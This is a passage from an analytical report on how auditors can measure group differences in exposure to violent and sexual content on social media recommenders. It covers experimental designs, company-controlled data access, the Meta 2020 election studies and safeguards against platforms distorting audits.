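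A panel on violent and sexual videos could follow the same steps. Auditors would recruit enough people from each group, label the videos the platform showed them, ask which ones they hadn't wanted, and compare each group's share. They would then repeat the comparison using only recommendations from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, because differences in whom people follow can't directly explain those. Violent videos are rarer than problematic ads in most feeds, so the panel would probably need more than 132 people.

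Studies that use test accounts are hard to use as evidence on gender because researchers often imitate only boys or only girls. Eltaher and colleagues describe a study by Baker and colleagues at Dublin City University that used ten accounts to examine what boys and young men see on YouTube Shorts and TikTok. In an Australian study, researchers had accounts like and follow influencers to see what YouTube then recommended to young men. In a third study, five TikTok accounts posed as 13-year-old girls. These studies looked for material such as misogyny, stereotypes and misinformation, so their figures don't measure violent or sexual content. Auditors also can't directly compare the boys' results in one study with the girls' results in another, because the accounts behaved differently and the researchers counted different things.

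### Four causes that look alike in a log

If an auditor finds that teenagers see more violence than adults, there are several possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy. The recommender may favour violence for younger viewers. Teenagers may choose to watch more of it, or follow people who post it. Uploaders may also produce more violent videos on the subjects teenagers like.

An auditor with a complete impression log can partly explain why exposure differs. If the log records where each impression came from, they can separate searches and followed accounts from recommendations the viewer didn't request. With a list of eligible videos, they can also check whether a subject popular with teenagers has more violent uploads. Saffari and Pierri made a similar check from outside the platform. In January, 41.7% of the videos that TikTok showed only to the Italian accounts were harmful,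 compared with 19.2% of those it also showed in another country. The second figure was no higher than the equivalent figures for France and Sweden, so Italy's higher exposure came from the videos shown only there. The researchers couldn't determine whether Italians uploaded more harmful videos or TikTok moderated them less.

Separating the recommender's effect from the viewer's own choices is much harder. Suppose 40% of teenagers and 10% of adults regularly watch fight videos to the end. The platform makes fights 6% of the feed for these viewers and 1% for everyone else, whatever their age. Fights then make up 3% of what teenagers see and 1.5% of what adults see. An auditor who compared teenagers and adults with the same viewing habits would find no gap, and might conclude that the teenagers' choices were responsible for the overall difference.

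That conclusion could be wrong because people can only watch what the platform offers them. If the recommender had shown teenagers more fights in their first week, it would have helped create the habit that later seemed to explain the gap. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that brings governments and AI experts together, describes this loop in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*. The recommender selects items based on people's earlier responses, then learns from how they respond to those items.

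The same report argues that logs may nevertheless be enough to study how users' behaviour affects recommendations, because an algorithm's output depends only on its inputs and so has no unknown outside causes. This is true in principle, but it helps only if the auditor has all the inputs. Teenagers and adults differ in their friends, phones, schools and hours of use as well as in what they watch, and a recommender may use hundreds of such signals. An auditor can't tell from the impressions alone which signal mattered, but could find out by rerunning the model with a single input changed.

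### Random assignment to a feed

An experiment avoids much of this difficulty. If a platform randomly gives some people a ranked feed and others a chronological one, the two sets should have similar tastes, friends and habits at the start. Any later difference beyond chance comes from the feed. Suppose violent posts made up these shares:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Effect of ranking |
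|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 3% | 5% | +2 points |
| Adults | 2% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |
| Gap | 1 point | 2.5 points | +1.5 points |

The 1-point gap in the chronological feeds comes from whom people follow and what those accounts post. Ranking adds another 1.5 points. With a log of only ranked feeds, the auditor would see a 2.5-point gap and couldn't tell how much of it came from ranking.

Twitter's study of political amplification is the best-known example of this design. Huszár and colleagues compared over 11 million accounts that stayed on the chronological timeline after 2016 with over 46 million that had ranked timelines. They measured which politicians and news sources gained from ranking, but they could have used the same records to measure which viewers saw more violent posts. GPAI's researchers suggested this kind of reuse for violent extremist material.

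The design may not fully separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow, which the table treats as a separate cause. The data came from 2020, four years after the assignment, and by then people with ranked feeds had probably discovered and followed different accounts. Random assignment also doesn't show why ranking affects teenagers more. The recommender might respond to their age, or it might respond because they spend longer looking at fights.

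Outside researchers have occasionally run their own randomised experiments. GPAI's report describes one by Wolfowicz and colleagues with young adults in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter. Half gave Twitter the usual information about themselves and their contacts, and the other half started without providing it, so the recommender had less data about them. After four months there was no overall difference in radicalisation, although the effect seemed to depend on how inward-looking a person's network was. The sample was small, and the researchers couldn't be sure that people followed their instructions. A platform can avoid both problems by changing the feed directly for millions of people.

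### Paired accounts that copy a real user

Test accounts that differ only in their declared age are more realistic if both copy a real person's viewing. A volunteer donates a viewing history of, say, 500 videos, with the time spent on each. The auditor creates two new accounts, one registered as 15 and the other as 30, and has both watch those videos for the same lengths of time as the volunteer did. Both accounts then scroll by the same rule, and the auditor compares the share of violent videos in the two feeds across many pairs.

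Another pair of accounts shows the effect of the volunteer's own choices. Both accounts have the same registered age and start by copying the same viewing history. One then continues to copy what the volunteer watched, while the other always plays the top recommendation. If 5% of the videos the first account plays are violent, compared with 2% for the second, the volunteer sought out more violence than the platform promoted. If the figures are reversed, the platform promoted more violence than the volunteer chose to watch.

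A single pair proves little, because even identical accounts get different feeds. If the violent share typically varies by 2 percentage points between identical accounts (as a standard deviation), an auditor would need about 31 pairs to measure the average gap to within ±1 point:

1.96 × √(2² + 2²) ÷ √31 ≈ 1

The copies also lack the volunteers' friends, location history and years of earlier activity. The results apply only to the kinds of people whose histories the auditor copied.

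A working group at the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which technology companies founded, also proposed simulated users, to find out which behaviours lead a recommender towards extremist material. It judged that researchers couldn't ethically or practically alter the behaviour of real users. It wanted companies to run the simulations internally, where they could make them more realistic. According to GPAI's report, the extra realism may be unnecessary, because a simulated user only needs to be realistic enough for the recommender to place it in one of the groups it has learned to recognise.

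### GPAI's proposal for company experiments

GPAI's researchers concluded that outsiders couldn't study how recommenders affect real users as well as companies can with the methods they already use. Platforms constantly run A/B tests, in which they randomly give users different versions of a recommender and compare the results, normally to learn which version keeps people engaged. GPAI proposed that companies also use these tests to answer questions of public interest, beginning with whether recommenders move people towards terrorist and violent extremist content.

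The proposal has three phases. In the first, outside researchers and the company's engineers agree on the question, the data and the form of the final paper. They register this plan before seeing any results, so that the company can't report only the flattering ones. The company's lawyers also check that the study protects users and trade secrets. In the second phase, the company runs the study, and outside researchers working inside the company confirm that it follows the plan. In the third, both sides publish a scientific paper.

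The researchers also had little terrorist material to measure, because platforms delete it as soon as they find it. One solution is to measure "adjacent" content, such as hate speech or posts that the platform considers borderline. The other is to use stored records from an earlier A/B test, which may include people's responses to videos that the platform only later identified as terrorist material. To study group differences, an auditor can also divide the users in an old test by age or gender without running a new one.

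Companies and citizens' groups raised objections when the forum discussed the plan. Users agree to A/B tests in a platform's terms of service, but it wasn't clear whether a study of extremism needed further consent. Twitter's lawyers had decided that its study didn't, because the company had created the chronological group to improve its product. Some participants worried about outside researchers seeing private data inside the company. Others asked how easily software built to test products could measure exposure to harm.

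These problems are manageable, but the proposal has made little progress. Twitter informally offered to run the study in 2022, before Musk took over. CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights*, a page from the Montreal centre that supports GPAI's work, reports that attempts to pilot the idea in companies met "some challenges" and that the project turned to EU institutions. GPAI's *Social Media Governance Project* (2024) calls A/B tests the "methodological gold standard" and proposes giving researchers access through the Digital Services Act. The EU's later rules list the results of past experiments among the data researchers can request, so the law now covers at least the part of the plan that relies on those results.

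### Experiments that could harm people

The most direct way to test whether violent recommendations affect teenagers differently would be to show more violent content to a randomly chosen group of them. No ethics board should approve this, because the teenagers would gain nothing, most wouldn't know they were taking part, and the researchers would expose them to the harm the research was meant to prevent.

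Researchers can usually learn what they need by randomly reducing exposure instead. Suppose a platform adds a stricter filter for a random half of its users, so nobody sees more violence than before. Among the filtered users, the violent share of what they see falls from 4% to 2.5% for teenagers and from 2% to 1.5% for adults, which narrows the gap from 2 percentage points to 1. The experiment would show that the platform could halve the gap with a filter it already has.

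Even with this design, once early results show that the filter works, the platform would be knowingly withholding protection from half of the children. It could agree beforehand to end the test at that point. It could also give everyone the filter in random order over several weeks, and compare those who have it with those still waiting.

A reduction experiment measures the effect of removing violence from feeds as they are now, which may differ from the effect of adding it. If a platform has already caused a surge in violent content by accident, as Instagram did, researchers can study the effects without exposing anyone to more violence themselves, but only if the company releases the records.

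### Which group differences are well supported

The best-supported difference among real people is that older Facebook users saw more problematic ads than younger ones. This difference appeared in a panel of 132 people, and again among only the ads that advertisers hadn't targeted. The evidence that women saw fewer problematic ads than men is nearly as strong, but that difference depends heavily on ads for financial products. Neither finding is about violent or sexual content.

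There is good evidence that protections for teenagers fail to keep out sexual content. Tests using accounts on TikTok and Instagram found such content, and a survey of Instagram users found that many young teenagers had seen sexual images they didn't want to see. There is weaker evidence that TikTok's restrictions reduce what it shows to accounts registered as 13-year-olds, because the pattern appeared in three countries but only in one month.

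The claim that platforms show 13-year-olds more harmful content than adults is based on a few accounts. It holds for some platforms, months and definitions of harm, but for others adults are shown more. The age comparisons for violence are too small or too broad to establish a difference in either direction.

Less is known about differences by gender and race. In the large experiment on X by Morosini and colleagues, changing an account's apparent gender had no significant average effect. But the experiment covered one platform around an election and tested only how the recommender responded to a display name. Men and women could still see very different amounts of violence because of what they watch and whom they follow. The advertising panel found some differences by race and ethnicity, but they were small, inconsistent and unrelated to violent or sexual videos.

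## Whether control over access distorts the findings

Better evidence on how exposure differs by age, gender and race would have to come largely from platforms' own records. A company that controls those records can shape an audit's findings without falsifying any data.

In an audit of teenagers' exposure to violence, the company can decline to take part or leave viewers' ages out of the dataset. It can also approve a query about average exposure but refuse one about the heaviest viewers, or answer a harmless query within a week and an awkward one after the auditors' grant has run out. If a result is surprising, the company can refuse the follow-up that would explain it. It can insist on reviewing the paper before publication.

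Control over access could distort the findings even when reviewers act in good faith. Queries about children and violence raise more privacy concerns than queries about cookery videos, so a reviewer may well refuse more of them.

### How refusals change the result

Suppose auditors ask a video site what share of under-18s' recommendations are sensitive in each of eight parts of the site. Each part makes the same number of recommendations, and the share for adults is 2% everywhere. The staff refuse the two queries they expect to look worst:

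| Part of the site | Under-18s' sensitive share | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Home feed | 2% | Approved |
| Suggestions after a video | 6% | Refused |
| Search results | 3% | Approved |
| Short clips | 7% | Refused |
| Sport | 1% | Approved |
| Music | 1% | Approved |
| News | 2% | Approved |
| Live video | 2% | Approved |

The true average share of sensitive content is 3% for under-18s and 2% for adults. The six approved answers for under-18s average 1.8%, so the auditors would wrongly report that under-18s see slightly less sensitive content than adults, even though every figure they published would be correct.

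If the staff had refused two queries at random, the published average could still have been wrong, but it would have been about as likely to overstate the truth as to understate it. Refusing queries because of their likely answers biases the average, and the bias grows with the staff's ability to predict those answers. In OpenMined's basic procedure, the staff don't need to predict anything because they see each result before deciding whether to release it.

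Auditors can add to the bias themselves. They may not submit queries they expect to be refused, and they may choose safer questions if they hope to be invited back.

Companies can also choose which researchers to work with. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Readers could learn of a link from the article itself in only 20%.

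These industry links don't show that any particular article is wrong. But if companies support researchers whose topics and methods tend to produce favourable results, the literature will contain more of those results even if every study is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry links were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. That fits the idea that industry shifts attention from products to users, though the study can't show that industry caused the difference.

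### Facebook's missing users

Researchers who receive data from a platform may not notice that much of it is missing. Through a consortium called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a dataset of publicly posted links, with counts of how many users had viewed, clicked and shared each one. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out the roughly half of its American users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. Researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

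Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the problem when he compared the dataset with figures Facebook had released that August on popular posts, as ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reported. Facebook blamed a technical error. It apologised to the researchers and told them the data for other countries were accurate, according to Engadget.

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was presumably not an attempt to mislead researchers. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier analysis with corrected data. The share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%, because the users missing from the original data had clicked on less of it.

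A limit that Facebook had disclosed distorted the results more. The dataset covered only links with at least 100 public shares, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links they see. In a representative panel without this limit, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook. When the researchers restricted the panel to links in Facebook's dataset, the figure rose to 7%, the same as in the corrected data. A platform that released data only on its most-shared videos could give a similarly false picture of violence, and researchers would need outside data to discover the distortion.

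### "Independence by permission"

In 2020, Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics began a large set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during that year's US election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say on how to design the studies and interpret the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence".

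Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Wagner observed 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours in meetings overall and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he didn't consider the project a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission".

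Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test a chronological feed, for example, but not new designs of their own that might reduce polarisation. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run it, but couldn't work with individual users' raw data themselves.

One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, then explained that another paper in the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta's staff had held something back. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

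Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments first, which they thought were the least likely to find large effects. This made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse than studies that combine several kinds of data. But when the first papers appeared in July 2023, more than two and a half years after the election, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented the results similarly. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal.

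An experiment outside the project suggests that Meta's limits on design may have mattered. In *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen discuss work by Piccardi and colleagues, who reranked posts expressing partisan animosity without a platform's collaboration. The reranking changed how people felt about the other party, whereas the changes Meta allowed in 2020 had no measurable effect on those feelings. The two sets of experiments differed in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but it shows why outsiders might want to test their own designs.

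### A feed that changed during the experiment

The best-known dispute over the project concerns its test of the chronological feed, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Volunteers saw either Facebook's ranked feed or posts with the newest first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that during the experiment Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November.

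The changes would have affected about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If people saw the same amount of content each day and the untrustworthy share was 24% lower on those days, the changes lowered the average share over the whole experiment by about 13%. Without them, the gap between the two feeds would have been about 32% instead of 41%. These estimates are rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the amount of election misinformation was also changing.

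Random assignment means the experiment's comparison is still valid for the feed that Facebook ran that autumn, but the findings may not apply to its usual feed. The original researchers said much the same in their reply and stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the changes. Wagner said the company had announced them publicly but the project's researchers hadn't discussed them widely.

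Meta had an obvious reason, unrelated to the study, to make the changes. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could alter its algorithm to look better when it knows researchers are watching. Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their experiments. If a video platform tightened its violence filter during an audit, the auditors could unknowingly report the result as normal.

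### Unwelcome results from cooperative studies

Meta's partnership also produced findings that the company probably did not want. One of the first four papers used data on 208 million US users. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), it found that the political news liberals and conservatives saw overlapped less than the political news available to them. Both the algorithm and users' own sharing contributed.

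Another paper, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, reported that people who left either platform for six weeks felt slightly better than people who left for only one. The difference was 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, which Northeastern University puts at about 15% to 22% of the effect of the average psychological intervention. Other results were more favourable to Meta. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, for example, found that removing political ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

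Twitter likewise published its own researchers' finding that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right in most of the countries they studied. These cases are good evidence that companies don't always suppress unwelcome results once a study is under way, but much weaker evidence about studies that companies never allow. Meta didn't renew the partnership for the 2024 election, as US Senator Markey (2024) complained in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

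### What research interfaces leave out

Platforms also shape findings through the public data they give researchers. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used one test account on Instagram and one on TikTok to record more than 4,000 recommended posts around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. When they tried to retrieve the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces, about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available.

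The Instagram figure is largely out of date. Meta had limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. It later lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5%.

Other gaps matter more for violent and sexual content. Meta leaves age-restricted material out of its interface because it doesn't consider that material publicly accessible. Deleted posts disappear from both companies' interfaces. By 4 March 2025, a week after the TikTok account stopped collecting, 23% of the posts it had collected were no longer available, many of them already played more than 100,000 times. Only 54% of the political posts remained online, compared with 79% of the others.

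Suppose a platform recommends 1,000 different videos, 40 of them violent. The platform later removes 30 of the violent videos, and users delete 60 of the others. A researcher who retrieves the remaining 910 would find that 1.1% are violent, although 4% of the recommended videos were. A platform that removes violent videos only after people have watched them could look nearly as safe as one that never recommended them.

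The interfaces also omit most of the data sent to a user's browser with a post. Researchers could get about 17% of the data fields for TikTok, according to a 2023 count, and 42% for Instagram, based on a single post. The names of some missing Instagram fields suggest that they record content warnings and limits on distribution. Without these fields, an auditor can't tell whether Instagram had classified a video as sensitive when recommending it.

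Researchers also have to accept conditions, and some platforms ask to see drafts before publication. Meta forbids combining its data with outside datasets without its written approval, which could obstruct the kind of comparison that exposed the error in Facebook's data.

### Thirteen gaps in X's published code

When X first released its code in 2023, Elon Musk said that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer tested this claim on the 2025 version by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to the code and data behind it. They found 13 gaps, several of which matter for sensitive content. Auditors can read the filters that remove posts labelled as gore, adult or violent, but not the instructions that Grok follows when it labels them. They therefore can't check whether the filters remove harmless posts or how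 much violence they miss.

The release can also make X look worse than it is, because it contains code that X's current timeline no longer uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in this old code, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check which parts still run could accuse X of practices it has abandoned.

Security justifies some omissions, but outsiders can't judge which ones, or confirm that the published code is the code X runs. The list of gaps is most useful as a guide to what vetted researchers should request. The list may already need revising, because X published a rewritten version of the code in January 2026 that the audit didn't cover.

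### Whether a platform could behave differently under audit

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses the case where a platform recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering. Such a platform can easily adjust its answers to make groups appear equal. To detect this, the auditor needs some independent knowledge of what honest answers would look like.

Independently collected data limit how far a platform can distort a result but don't rule out distortion. Suppose volunteers' feeds suggest that violent videos make up between 4% and 6% of what teenagers see. The auditor has good reason to suspect manipulation if the platform reports 1%, but won't notice if it reports 4% when the true figure is 6%. Checking against outside data is also the defence that auditors use most in practice, and Giglietto used it with Facebook's dataset.

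A platform that knows what the auditor already knows can give false answers that are consistent with it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes using cryptography to hide the auditor's queries from the company. This would be hard to combine with approval of each query, because a reviewer has to read a query to approve it.

Auditors already use unannounced test accounts as another defence. The platform can't prepare for an audit it doesn't know about, although it may recognise automated accounts from their behaviour. Auditors can also use test accounts to check whether a platform's log is complete, provided the platform can't edit the log after learning which accounts belong to the auditors.

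Signed logs would prevent such editing. Each night, the platform would compute a hash of that day's impressions, sign it and send it to a third party. If the log were changed later, it would no longer match the hash. The auditor would later name the test accounts and check that the log included their impressions. If the platform had left out one in five violent impressions at random, an auditor whose accounts had been shown 20 such impressions would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. Without the test accounts, the auditor could detect only changes made after that night and would miss impressions left out from the start.

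This defence doesn't seem to exist yet in approved-query audits.

Methods for proving that the agreed code ran are more developed. According to Beers and Toner, the secure enclave in OpenMined's trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute produced certificates showing that it had run only the code both sides approved. The Dailymotion and LinkedIn audits didn't use enclaves.

Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a company prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly, without revealing the data or requiring anyone to trust special hardware. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies them to auditing. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), they still require far too much computation for large language models. Counting violent impressions is a much simpler calculation, so this may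 be less of an obstacle there. The proof would still need to refer to a signed log, because a correct calculation on incomplete data gives a wrong answer.

### Safeguards for approved queries

These technical checks can't stop a platform from refusing to answer an important question. To prevent that, auditors and the platform need to agree on rules before the first query.

Auditors should register their questions, the data fields they need and their formulas with an outside body. The platform then couldn't deny that they had asked, and the auditors couldn't drop uninteresting results without saying so. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) similarly recommends combining advance registration with audits of code and data to expose companies that disclose only their best-looking models. Registration gives the platform advance notice of what the auditors will look for, so the main queries should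 cover weeks already in the log. Auditors could add follow-up questions later if they label them as such.

Reviewers should decide whether to approve each query before anyone runs it on the real data. If they approve it, the platform should release the result unless the result would identify someone.

A public log should list every query, the decision and the reason for any refusal. In the example of the eight parts of a video site, readers would then know that two answers were missing, and could calculate that under-18s see more sensitive content than adults overall if the missing parts average more than 2.5%. That would be easy to believe, since search results alone are at 3%. The reasons need to be specific enough to check, such as "one age group has fewer than 100 viewers" rather than "privacy". Without such a log, outsiders can't tell whether the Dailymotion auditors asked for figures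 by age and were refused, or never asked.

Each query also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which it would count as refused in the log. Otherwise a platform could avoid logged refusals by never deciding. The platform should also give the auditors a dated list of significant changes to its recommender during the study period. Such a list would have prevented much of the argument over Facebook's feed.

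An auditor whose query is refused should be able to appeal to someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a panel that both sides chose at the start. The panel would read the query, hear the platform's objection and perhaps suggest a safer version, for example one with broader age groups. In a voluntary audit, the panel couldn't force the platform to answer, but a platform that rejected its advice would have to do so publicly.

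Finally, the platform shouldn't be able to block publication. It could have 30 days to check a draft for personal data and point out mistakes, and it could publish a reply. The auditors should also be free to report the platform's refusals and any decision it makes to end the audit early, since a company could otherwise hide an unwelcome result by cancelling the project.
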